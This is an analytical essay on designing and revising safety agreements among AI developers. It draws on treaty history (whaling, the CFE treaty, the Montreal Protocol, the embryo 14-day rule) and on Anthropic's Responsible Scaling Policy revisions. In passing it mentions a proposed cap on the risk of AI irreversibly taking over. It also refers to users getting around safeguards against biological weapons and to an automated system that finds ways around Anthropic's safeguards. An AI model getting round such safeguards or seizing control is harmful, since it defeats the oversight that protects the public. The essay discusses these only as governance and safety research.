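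A developer might say that it needs a new model immediately to repair a dangerous software flaw, and its rivals might be unable to tell whether this is true. They only need to verify that the developer has paid the penalty, not that the emergency is real. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the institution likewise only checks that a country has paid the penalty and informs the other governments. Countries pay voluntarily to preserve their reputation for cooperating.

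In the earlier example of exemptions from a waiting period, a fee paid to an outsider could cost more than the exemption was worth, but a fee paid to the rival did not. World trade rules resemble the second arrangement because a country that uses the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. AI developers could compensate rivals by accepting extra waiting time, which might raise fewer legal questions than money.

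Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. If a party can obtain relief later, it has less reason to fight over every detail at the start. This eases the problem Fearon identified, that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last.

The clause works less well in a race that one suspension could decide. A developer that wins during the one-quarter suspension may not care about an obligation due the next quarter. The clause would have to require the developer to meet that obligation in advance, and even that might not deter it if the prize were large enough.

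### Expiry dates and planned renegotiation

In the random sample of treaties that Barbara Koremenos describes in *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a limited term. More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have one. Many political scientists would instead expect states to make credible promises by tying their own hands.

Her earlier article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), offers an explanation. States often don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them until they have lived under it. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation.

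Suppose two developers agree on a compute limit that will earn one of them 5 a quarter and the other 1, but neither knows which it will be. If they raced instead, each would earn 2 a quarter. They find out who benefits more after four quarters. If the agreement doesn't provide for changing its terms, the disadvantaged developer then leaves and both race for the remaining 16 quarters, so each can expect 4 × 3 + 16 × 2 = 44 at the outset. If they instead renegotiate after the fourth quarter, at a cost of 4 each, and divide the gains equally from then on, each can expect 4 × 3 + 16 × 3 − 4 = 56.

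Renegotiation is less useful when results are noisy. After four quarters, an AI developer may be behind because the limit suits its rival or because its own research went badly. The parties could easily mistake one for the other and adjust the terms to compensate for bad luck. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, which tests these ideas on a random sample of agreements, found that states limit an agreement's duration more often when they face more uncertainty and less often when doing so is burdensome. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) argues that states reopen investment treaties after learning about their legal and political consequences.

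An expiry date requires no evidence that circumstances have changed, because every party can tell when the date has passed. It also eases Dziuda and Loeper's problem of the changing default, because a cautious party can more safely accept a relaxation that ends automatically.

However, a sunset clause, which ends the rule unless the parties renew it, makes cheating more tempting as the date approaches. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for complying, 5 for cheating, 1 for racing and a discount factor of 0.9), inspectors had to catch 11% of violations to deter cheating. If the parties think there is only a 50% chance of renewal, inspectors have to catch 22% in the last quarter, even if a renewed agreement would be permanent. If everyone knows that renewal is impossible, each developer does better by cheating in the last quarter. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developers then have no future cooperation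 to lose by cheating in the quarter before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so they never cooperate at all.

What happens by default on the expiry date also favours one side. If the rule lapses, a developer that dislikes it only has to refuse to renew, whereas a developer that likes the rule has the advantage if it continues until the parties agree on a replacement. A scheduled review that keeps the old rule in force preserves more protection than a sunset clause but does less to prevent lock-in.

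### Caps that leave freedom below a limit

Sometimes a rule can adapt without any procedure for changing it. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does. The bank should respond to what it knows, but it is tempted to stimulate the economy with unexpected inflation. They found that the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it.

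A limit on the share of computing power a developer may use for capabilities research works similarly. Suppose the safest useful share is 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, each equally likely, and only the developer knows which. The developer always prefers a share 5 percentage points higher than the safest useful one.

| Right share | Choice without a cap | Choice with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
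| 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 25% | 15% |

The developer misses the right share by an average of 5 points without a cap and 3.75 points with the cap. A rule requiring exactly 15% in every case would also give an average error of 5 points. The cap does better because it makes some use of the developer's private knowledge.

If the developer wanted 10 points more than it should have, it would choose 15% in all four cases, and the cap would work like a fixed rule. Athey and colleagues likewise found that the best cap tightens as the temptation grows, until it leaves no discretion. Developers in an intense race would probably stay at the cap most of the time.

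Inspectors would have to measure only the share, not the circumstances that made a particular share right. A minimum waiting period has the same advantage, since any company can wait longer without asking its rivals. But a cap lets each developer go lower, not higher. If 20% becomes safe for everyone, the developers need some other way to raise the cap.

### Updates by a body empowered in advance

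A delegated update lets a body change a rule without new consent from every party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies heavily on delegated updates. Led by the United States and China, the treaty would stop development of AI far more capable than humans. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

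Such thresholds need frequent adjustment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now could match one 27 times as large today. The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Even if the ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could, after three years, match one about 3.4 times as large today.

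The draft provides several ways to change the terms or leave:

| Action | Who can take it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a threshold | Head of the technical body | Delay must pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it |
| Ordinary technical change | Technical body | Any member of the Executive Council can veto it |
| Amendment of the treaty | Executive Council | All its members must agree |
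| General review | Conference of all parties | Every three years |
| Withdrawal | Any party | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large AI chip clusters |

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues kept it small so that it could act quickly. If each party independently has an 80% chance of approving a change, two parties would both approve it 64% of the time, while six would all approve it 26% of the time. The drawback is that every other country could recommend an amendment but not vote on it.

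Delegation spares the parties from having to define or verify a triggering event in advance, but they have to trust the technical body to recognise one. The draft lets that body test models developers have trained within the limits, to see whether the thresholds have become too generous. But both countries would have to accept its judgement of the results, or at least not veto it.

The two vetoes make the draft hard to weaken under short-term pressure, as Scher and colleagues intended. They also make it hard to enforce against China or the United States, because either could block a challenge inspection at its own sites. An official body orders these inspections after credible reports of a violation, but they require consensus on the Executive Council. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies, and the draft allows any party to respond to a serious violation with sabotage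 or, as a last resort, military force. A strike on a nuclear power could hurt the attacker as much as the target. By Farrell and Maskin's reasoning, both sides would then have a strong incentive to talk instead.

The withdrawal terms are so strict that a powerful country might prefer to violate the treaty openly. Scher and colleagues chose strict terms because they think a single country that builds such a system endangers everyone. The treaty has no expiry date. They suggest lifting the limits only after the world meets conditions such as a years-long record of success in AI alignment research and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the details open. A country that wanted to keep the limits could easily dispute whether the world had met the conditions.

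*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes delegation at an earlier stage, before governments know what limits they need. It argues that governments may lock in poorly designed rules if they act too early, or lose the chance to act if they wait too long. It therefore recommends that governments first build the capacity to regulate, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and the ability to test models, and that they write definitions regulators can update faster and more reliably than those fixed in statutes.

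A law might cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and smaller models might later become just as dangerous. If the law let an agency change the definition of a covered model, the agency could include the smaller models without a new law. But a captured or hostile agency could narrow the definition just as quickly. If the agency could only extend the definition, companies would have more reason to oppose giving it that power.

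Some proposals rely less on anyone's judgement. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month waiting period, the level of capability allowed in AI research would rise as models aged, without a vote. Applying this rule would take little more than a calendar and records of how models are used. The group also proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to published safety research, starting at perhaps 5%. Regulators would adjust the scheme until it produced safety progress without much progress in capabilities, then raise the minimum to about 25%, so someone would have to judge what the research had achieved.

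### Commitments that depend on what others do

A conditional commitment binds a party only while a stated condition holds, such as its rivals keeping to the same limit. This protects a developer from being the only one to hold back, which is its main fear in an assurance game. The commitment ends when the condition fails, so nobody has to negotiate a release.

The AI Futures Project would apply this idea to a limit on the risk that American developers may impose on the world. The government would first set the limit at a level the United States could meet without China's cooperation. It could tighten the limit if China introduced similar regulation and relax it if China accelerated. In the group's example, each of three companies would be allowed to create an average risk of about 1% a month that AI would irreversibly take over. The group calls this level of risk enormously high but estimates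 that the limit would reduce the total risk from 75% to about 40%.

If the parties can't verify the condition, a false alarm can end the agreement. Suppose six developers each promise to hold back as long as all the others do, and all keep their promises. If each developer has a 2% chance each quarter of being wrongly judged to have cheated, the agreement has an 11% chance of collapsing each quarter and lasts, on average, just over two years.

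The developers could instead agree to continue as long as no more than one appears to be cheating. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of collapse falls to about 0.6% a quarter. But a developer that believed all the others were honest could then cheat without ending the agreement, so the group would need a separate penalty for a single violator. A penance of the kind Farrell and Maskin described would punish that developer without releasing the rest from the agreement.

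Conditions can also determine when a restriction ends. In Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal, developers that had paused together would resume only when they had reached a safety threshold. This threshold might be higher than the one that triggered the pause, so that the model had to pass a more demanding and varied set of tests. If test scores vary by chance, a single threshold could cause the whole industry to pause and resume several times because of one model close to the line. A gap between the two thresholds makes this less likely, but a wide gap could prolong a pause after the danger had passed.

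Alaga and Schuett did not specify either threshold. They expected the decision to resume to depend on technical, social and organisational factors, and thought that whoever made it would probably need discretion. They described four versions of the scheme, which assign the decision to different people:

| Version | Who decides when work can resume |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer |
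| Pausing agreement | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | A single auditor that tests every developer's models |
| Legal requirement | A regulator |

The voluntary version has no enforcer, but it is the easiest to revise because public expectations can change faster than a contract. Under a collective agreement, developers whose own models had passed the tests would want to end a pause early, while a company that had fallen behind might welcome the extra time. Alaga and Schuett favoured the mutual auditor, which would also update the tests with the developers' advice, so the rule could change with the technology without a new contract. Alaga and Schuett warned, however, that companies might hesitate to give one organisation so much power.

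A pausing agreement among AI developers could contain an unintended escape clause. In many legal systems, courts rarely force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer might pay the agreed fine and keep working. If the fine were small compared with the value of a few months' lead, only the damage to its reputation would deter the developer.

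## Four international rules that were revised, frozen or abandoned

Governments have long written terms for review, amendment and exit into their agreements, so history offers some evidence of how these terms work when circumstances change. Four well-known rules had very different outcomes. The moratorium on commercial whaling has barely changed in 40 years. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe collapsed after its members failed to bring an agreed update into force. The members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer have tightened it repeatedly. Scientists loosened the 14-day limit on embryo research in their own guidelines, but most countries that had made it law kept it.

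### The whaling moratorium

International limits on whaling began with agreements that competing companies hunting in the Antarctic made with each other in the 1930s, and governments soon followed with their own (Gambell, *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, 1993). These led to the convention of 1946, which created the International Whaling Commission. The convention's stated aim was to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry" (preamble, quoted in Legal Planet, *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission*, 2018).

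The International Whaling Commission (IWC) can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. A new limit needs no ratification, but a member that objects in time is not bound by it. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, one vote more than necessary, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the decision: scientists knew too little about the stocks for members to agree on catch limits, and members differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all.

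The members promised to assess the effects of the ban by 1990 and to consider other limits. They set no end date for the ban, so the limit stays at zero unless they agree on another. Changing the limit takes three-quarters of the votes, as imposing the ban did, so just over a quarter is enough to keep it.

The scientific work produced a procedure for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. The Commission has never used it, because members first wanted a scheme of inspection and observation, and by 2007 they recognised that their talks had reached an impasse, according to IISD's *Summary report, 24–28 October 2016* (2016).

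A ban on commercial whaling is easier to police than a quota because any commercial catch is a violation, whereas a quota requires someone to count the whales and identify the species. Members who wanted to keep the ban therefore only had to disagree about inspection. According to Animal People's *Whales for missiles*, Greenpeace and other campaigners argued that disputes over monitoring could delay whaling indefinitely, even after the catch procedure was approved. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, told US vice-president Al Gore that nobody should be able to use legal loopholes to keep the ban once members had worked out an inspection scheme. Similar disputes could hold up AI developers who tried to replace a waiting period with a safety test, because the test would be harder to verify.

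The ban has outlasted the scientific problem that helped to justify it, but this doesn't prove that the members are locked in, because many of them don't want to change it. The British government, for example, calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, an objection that doesn't depend on how many whales there are.

The majority has also shifted. *Another close call* reports that in 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 members voted 40 to 27 for the Florianópolis Declaration, which describes the Commission's purpose as conserving whales. If a simple majority had been enough, members might have lifted the ban in 2006 and restored it in 2018.

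The high threshold frustrates both sides. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that a resolution that could have reopened the way to commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of the Commission's October 2026 meeting in Hobart. At the same meeting, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that Finland and Luxembourg, which supported the sanctuary, had not sent anyone.

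Countries that wanted to hunt found ways around the ban:

- **Objection.** Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, according to University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway still hunts under its own.
- **Leaving and returning.** Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, as IISD recounts. It resumed its whaling programme in 2006.
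- **Research permits.** The convention allows whaling for science, which Japan used for three decades.
- **Leaving for good.** Japan left the Commission in 2019 and has since hunted commercially as a non-member.

Whalers killed more than 44,000 whales in these ways between 1986 and August 2024, according to the campaign group EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). The exits weakened the ban but may also have helped preserve it, because a country that can hunt anyway has less reason to fight to change the rules. Weak demand has also limited catches, and was part of the reason Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026).

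### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It set equal limits on the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each alliance could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. The parties exchanged data on their forces and inspected each other's sites.

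The treaty had no expiry date and took effect in November 1992, according to NTI. By then, both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. When former pact members began to join NATO, the treaty still counted their weapons as belonging to the other side.

In 1996 the parties agreed to change the limits on forces at the treaty area's northern and southern edges, where Russia wanted more freedom. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance limits with national ones. Every party had to ratify it before it could take effect, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did so, according to SIPRI.

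The United States and its allies refused to ratify the adapted treaty while Russian forces remained in Moldova and Georgia. Russia had promised at the signing to withdraw them, but it disputed that their presence justified delaying ratification. It also complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia were under no limits, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty, so it no longer provided data or accepted the limits on its forces.

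Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023. Its foreign ministry said the original treaty had "lost touch with reality" (Daily Sabah). NATO suspended the treaty the same day because it would be "unsustainable" for its members to comply while Russia did not, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NATO suspends European Conventional Armed Forces treaty after Russia's withdrawal* (2023).

This is a clearer failure to revise than the whaling ban, because all the parties had signed the replacement. NATO's members withheld their final consent to get something else they wanted, a known risk when every party has a veto. In their view, Russia had not kept its part of the bargain.

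Better verification would not have solved the problem, because inspectors could count tanks but couldn't settle whether Russia's promises about Moldova and Georgia were a condition of the new limits. Even if the new limits had been ratified, they suited everyone in 1999 and might not have survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of the rest of Ukraine in 2022. But the outdated limits did hasten the treaty's collapse by giving Russia a reasonable complaint and an excuse to leave.

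### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, damage the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists soon found that these cuts were too small. In 1990 the parties agreed to stop using these CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

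They could do this quickly because the protocol has two procedures for change:

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical use** | Tighter limits on substances already listed | Adding new substances |
| **Needs ratification** | No | Yes |
| **Whom it binds** | Every party | Only parties that ratify it |
| **When it takes effect** | Normally six months after the parties receive notice | After enough parties have ratified it |

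The parties to the Montreal Protocol base adjustments on regular scientific and technical assessments. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause that makes the result binding on all parties. A country can't opt out of an adjustment the way it can opt out of a whaling catch limit.

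The parties have used both procedures at the same meeting. In 1997 they adopted an amendment that needed ratification and also tightened controls on listed substances, a change that did not need ratification, according to the University of Oregon.

The slower procedure can take many years. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products and do little harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties negotiated for seven years before agreeing in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to reduce them. The amendment then needed at least 20 ratifications and could not take effect before January 2019, according to the depositary's notice in the United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment* (2016).

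Compliance checks rely mostly on countries' own reports. EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol* defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The reported figures can be checked against each other, since one country's exports should match other countries' imports, and against measurements of the gases in the air. In 2018 such measurements revealed that someone was again producing CFC-11, which the protocol had phased out. Rival AI developers have no equivalent of the atmosphere, which anyone can test for signs of cheating without entering a factory.

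The protocol is good evidence that parties can update a rule without starting again, but the updates mostly tightened it. Its members wanted to get rid of the same chemicals, and industry was developing substitutes. The protocol is weaker evidence on whether rivals could agree to relax a limit that had become too strict, when some would gain from the change and others would fear it.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

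The 14-day limit bars researchers from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board proposed it in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock did the same in 1984 (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*). At about 14 days, the first visible sign of the body's organisation appears, a line of cells called the primitive streak. Twinning also seems to be impossible after that point.

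Warnock wanted a number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* reports that almost every country that expressly permits embryo research has adopted some version of the 14-day limit.

Researchers accepted the limit easily because it prevented nothing they could do at the time. When the committees proposed it, embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days. It began to restrict research in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for almost two weeks and stopped their experiments to comply. AI developers might likewise find it easiest to agree on a limit none of them can reach yet, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they would comply once they could exceed it.

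Around the same time, scientists began to build models of embryos from stem cells, which do not start with fertilisation and so have no obvious day to start counting from. Matthews and colleagues point out that a model could imitate an event from about day 17 of normal development in less than 14 days. The new technique made the number of days a less reliable measure of development, much as better algorithms can make computing power a less reliable measure of an AI model's capabilities.

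The International Society for Stem Cell Research reconsidered the 14-day limit when it next revised its guidelines. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) describes 14 months of discussion in a working group of scientists and ethicists. Most members favoured extending the limit and some dissented, but all agreed to remove research beyond 14 days from the list of prohibited activities. A specialised committee could now consider such experiments one by one, where the law allowed them and the public broadly supported them.

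The society reviews its guidelines only every five years, so the group did not want to wait. Critics thought the group had acted too soon. The Royal Society of Canada published an argument that the scientists had no legitimate reason to drop the limit before a public debate, which might have favoured keeping or even shortening it. It also warned that countries without relevant laws could become havens for controversial research. The people who changed the guidelines included researchers who would be freer as a result, so their agreement is weak evidence that the change was right.

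The society has since tightened one part of its rules. In 2021 it required full review only for models that represented a whole embryo. In its 2025 guidelines, it extended this requirement to all organised three-dimensional models and told researchers to set time limits tied to stages of development, according to *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*.

National laws have changed less. In Britain, exceeding 14 days is a crime. The regulator has recommended a longer limit and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics is reviewing the question, but Parliament has not changed the law. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, but kept the 14-day limit (Infobae, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026).

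The contrast suggests that a rule is harder to change once it becomes law, but the two groups of decision-makers also wanted different things. Legislators answer to voters who may object to any research on embryos. Even people who want to change the limit disagree on a replacement. Some propose 28 days, some a later biological event, and others a review of each experiment. Legislators may have kept the law more because of that disagreement than because a new one is difficult to pass.

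### Why the outcomes differed

| Rule | Who can change it | How others check compliance | Shared aim | How a party can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters of members voting | Mostly members' own catch reports | No | About six months' notice, or an objection made in time |
| European forces treaty | All parties, by ratification | Data exchanges and site inspections | Less and less | 150 days' notice |
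| Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | Consensus, or two-thirds with the majorities described above | National reports and measurements of the air | Yes | One year's notice after an initial period |
| 14-day limit | The scientists' society for guidelines, legislatures for laws | Laboratory records, with licensing in some countries | In part | Freely under guidelines, but not under a criminal law |

Voting rules seem to have mattered more to these outcomes than verification, which was probably not decisive. The European treaty collapsed despite having the most intrusive inspections, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded even though it relied largely on self-reporting. A rule allowing amendment by a two-thirds majority could have let members update the European treaty without waiting for every parliament to ratify the changes, although Russia or the NATO members might then have refused to join.

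An easy procedure does not guarantee that rules will be revised, however. Both the Whaling Commission and the parties to the Montreal Protocol can change binding limits without new ratification, but only the Montreal parties have done so regularly in recent decades. The most obvious difference is that the Montreal parties still shared a goal. They even managed to add HFCs through the slower procedure, which requires ratification. An easy procedure may also help parties stay in agreement, because they have fewer reasons to fall out over a rule if they can fix its faults.

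Easy exit had opposite effects on whaling and on European security. Japan's departure from the Whaling Commission gave Britain no reason to start whaling, but once Russia stopped limiting its forces, its neighbours had good reason to do the same. AI developers in a race resemble the European states because each is worse off if a rival abandons a shared rule. An outdated voluntary rule among developers would therefore be more likely to collapse than to survive for decades like the whaling ban.

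### How unusual these agreements are

Four famous cases can't show how often rules become locked in, because people remember agreements that caused long disputes or achieved a great deal and forget those that expired quietly. Koremenos avoided this problem by drawing a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

| Provision | How often it appears in the sample |
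|---|---|
| Limited duration | Most agreements, including over 80% of economic and just over half of environmental ones |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |

The whaling ban, the European treaty and the Montreal Protocol all lack an expiry date, but the typical agreement in the sample has one. If half of all agreements had no expiry date, three chosen at random would all lack one only one time in eight. The cases above therefore probably make international rules look more permanent than they usually are. Many agreements with an end date are followed by another, so one that disappears from a list of treaties has not necessarily failed.

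The sample shows what governments wrote into their agreements, but not how well those provisions worked. A government may have a withdrawal clause but find the consequences of using it too serious, and parties may renew an outdated agreement out of habit. Still, governments include expiry dates far more often than escape clauses, perhaps because it is easier to verify that a date has passed than that an emergency exists.

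### Agreements between companies

Companies can change an agreement faster than states can. A board can approve new terms in an afternoon, while dozens of parliaments may have to ratify a treaty amendment. Companies can also abandon an agreement faster, and a new chief executive or owner may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise.

The law treats agreements between companies differently from agreements between states. The Montreal Protocol is partly an agreement to produce less of certain ozone-depleting chemicals. If the manufacturers had privately agreed on the same cuts, American antitrust authorities could have treated them as a cartel. But companies have one advantage over states, because a government can turn their agreement into law and enforce it against all of them. No authority can do the same for an agreement between the United States and China.

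The parties also change more quickly in AI than in arms control. Russia complained that four small countries were outside the European limits, but these were existing states that did not overtake it. A new AI company might overtake today's leading developers within two years. An agreement among those developers would need a way to admit newcomers, or its members would soon be limiting themselves while their strongest competitor was free.

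The biggest difference may be the time available for revision. Members of the whaling commission gave themselves eight years for their review, and the Montreal parties took seven to agree on HFCs. Even the protocol's fast procedure normally takes six months after notice. Google released four frontier AI models in about six weeks in the autumn of 2026, so if developers copied that procedure, a correction could take effect several model generations too late.

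## How AI developers' own rules have been revised

AI developers have had their own written safety rules since 2023, and have changed them much faster than governments changed the whaling ban or the limits on European armies. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its main policy in under three years. But it needed no other company's agreement for these changes, and developers have far less experience changing rules they share.

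### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. ASL-3 was meant to stop ordinary criminals from stealing a model and users from getting its help with biological weapons. ASL-4 would have to keep out state-backed thieves. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would stop training and releasing the models that needed them until it could. Anthropic still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

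Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing on a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

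The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main changes:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two, and drops a promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
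| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives the company's trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
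| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold, and lets fewer employees see full risk reports |

Some of these changes fixed rules that worked badly. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff had wanted to do them properly (Anthropic, 2026). Extending the interval between tests to six months made more sense than rushing them to meet a deadline.

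Other revisions removed or narrowed a duty shortly before it would have mattered. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The changelog shows that Anthropic had dropped that promise less than two months earlier. A change that narrowed the security requirement on insiders took effect eight days before the release. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees who might steal the model. That argument is reasonable, but a requirement doesn't restrain a company much if the company can narrow it the week before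 it applies.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give rivals, regulators or the public advance notice.

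### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved security against state-backed thieves into the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations, but that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

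Anthropic's own plans consist mostly of research, monitoring and disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that covers its released models and the riskier internal ones. It also publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, some of which it has met. For example, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards almost three months before the target date. Anthropic chose that goal and judged the result itself, so this is only modest evidence that non-binding goals work.

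An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it has a significant lead.
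- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match their precautions and delay its own models until it does.

The third promise is to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard when this is affordable, but it does not necessarily require delaying anything.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy used to start with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones, which the company raises if rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. The table shows a close race, in which Anthropic has no clear lead.

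| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| They are careful | Full safeguards or a pause | Match them, with a delay if necessary |
| It can't tell | Full safeguards or a pause | No delay required |
| They are careless | May lower its safeguards | No delay required |

If Anthropic could establish how careful its rivals are in only one case out of five, its old policy would have required full safeguards or a pause in at least 80% of cases, while its new policy would require it to match its rivals' level of care in at most 20%. Developers can see little of what happens inside other companies, so the new promises will rarely bind Anthropic unless outside evaluators supply the evidence.

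### Two explanations for the change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the policy's revision as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected this to happen, although it said the situation "has not yet arisen".

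Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, puts the emphasis elsewhere. He had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision as first and foremost a matter of correcting design flaws, and says he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thinks the old policy had mixed effects:

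- **Misuse.** It led many departments to work together on stopping users from getting around the safeguards against biological weapons. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have achieved this without the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.
- **Theft.** It concentrated security work on a few measures, such as limits on how quickly data can leave the company's computers. Anthropic may have neglected many small, dull improvements as a result.
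- **Future levels.** He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves within about two years except to pause, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore had little reason to work towards the standard with any urgency.

Karnofsky also thinks the policy's designers were wrong to imagine a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused when the evidence was this unclear might seem to be raising a false alarm.

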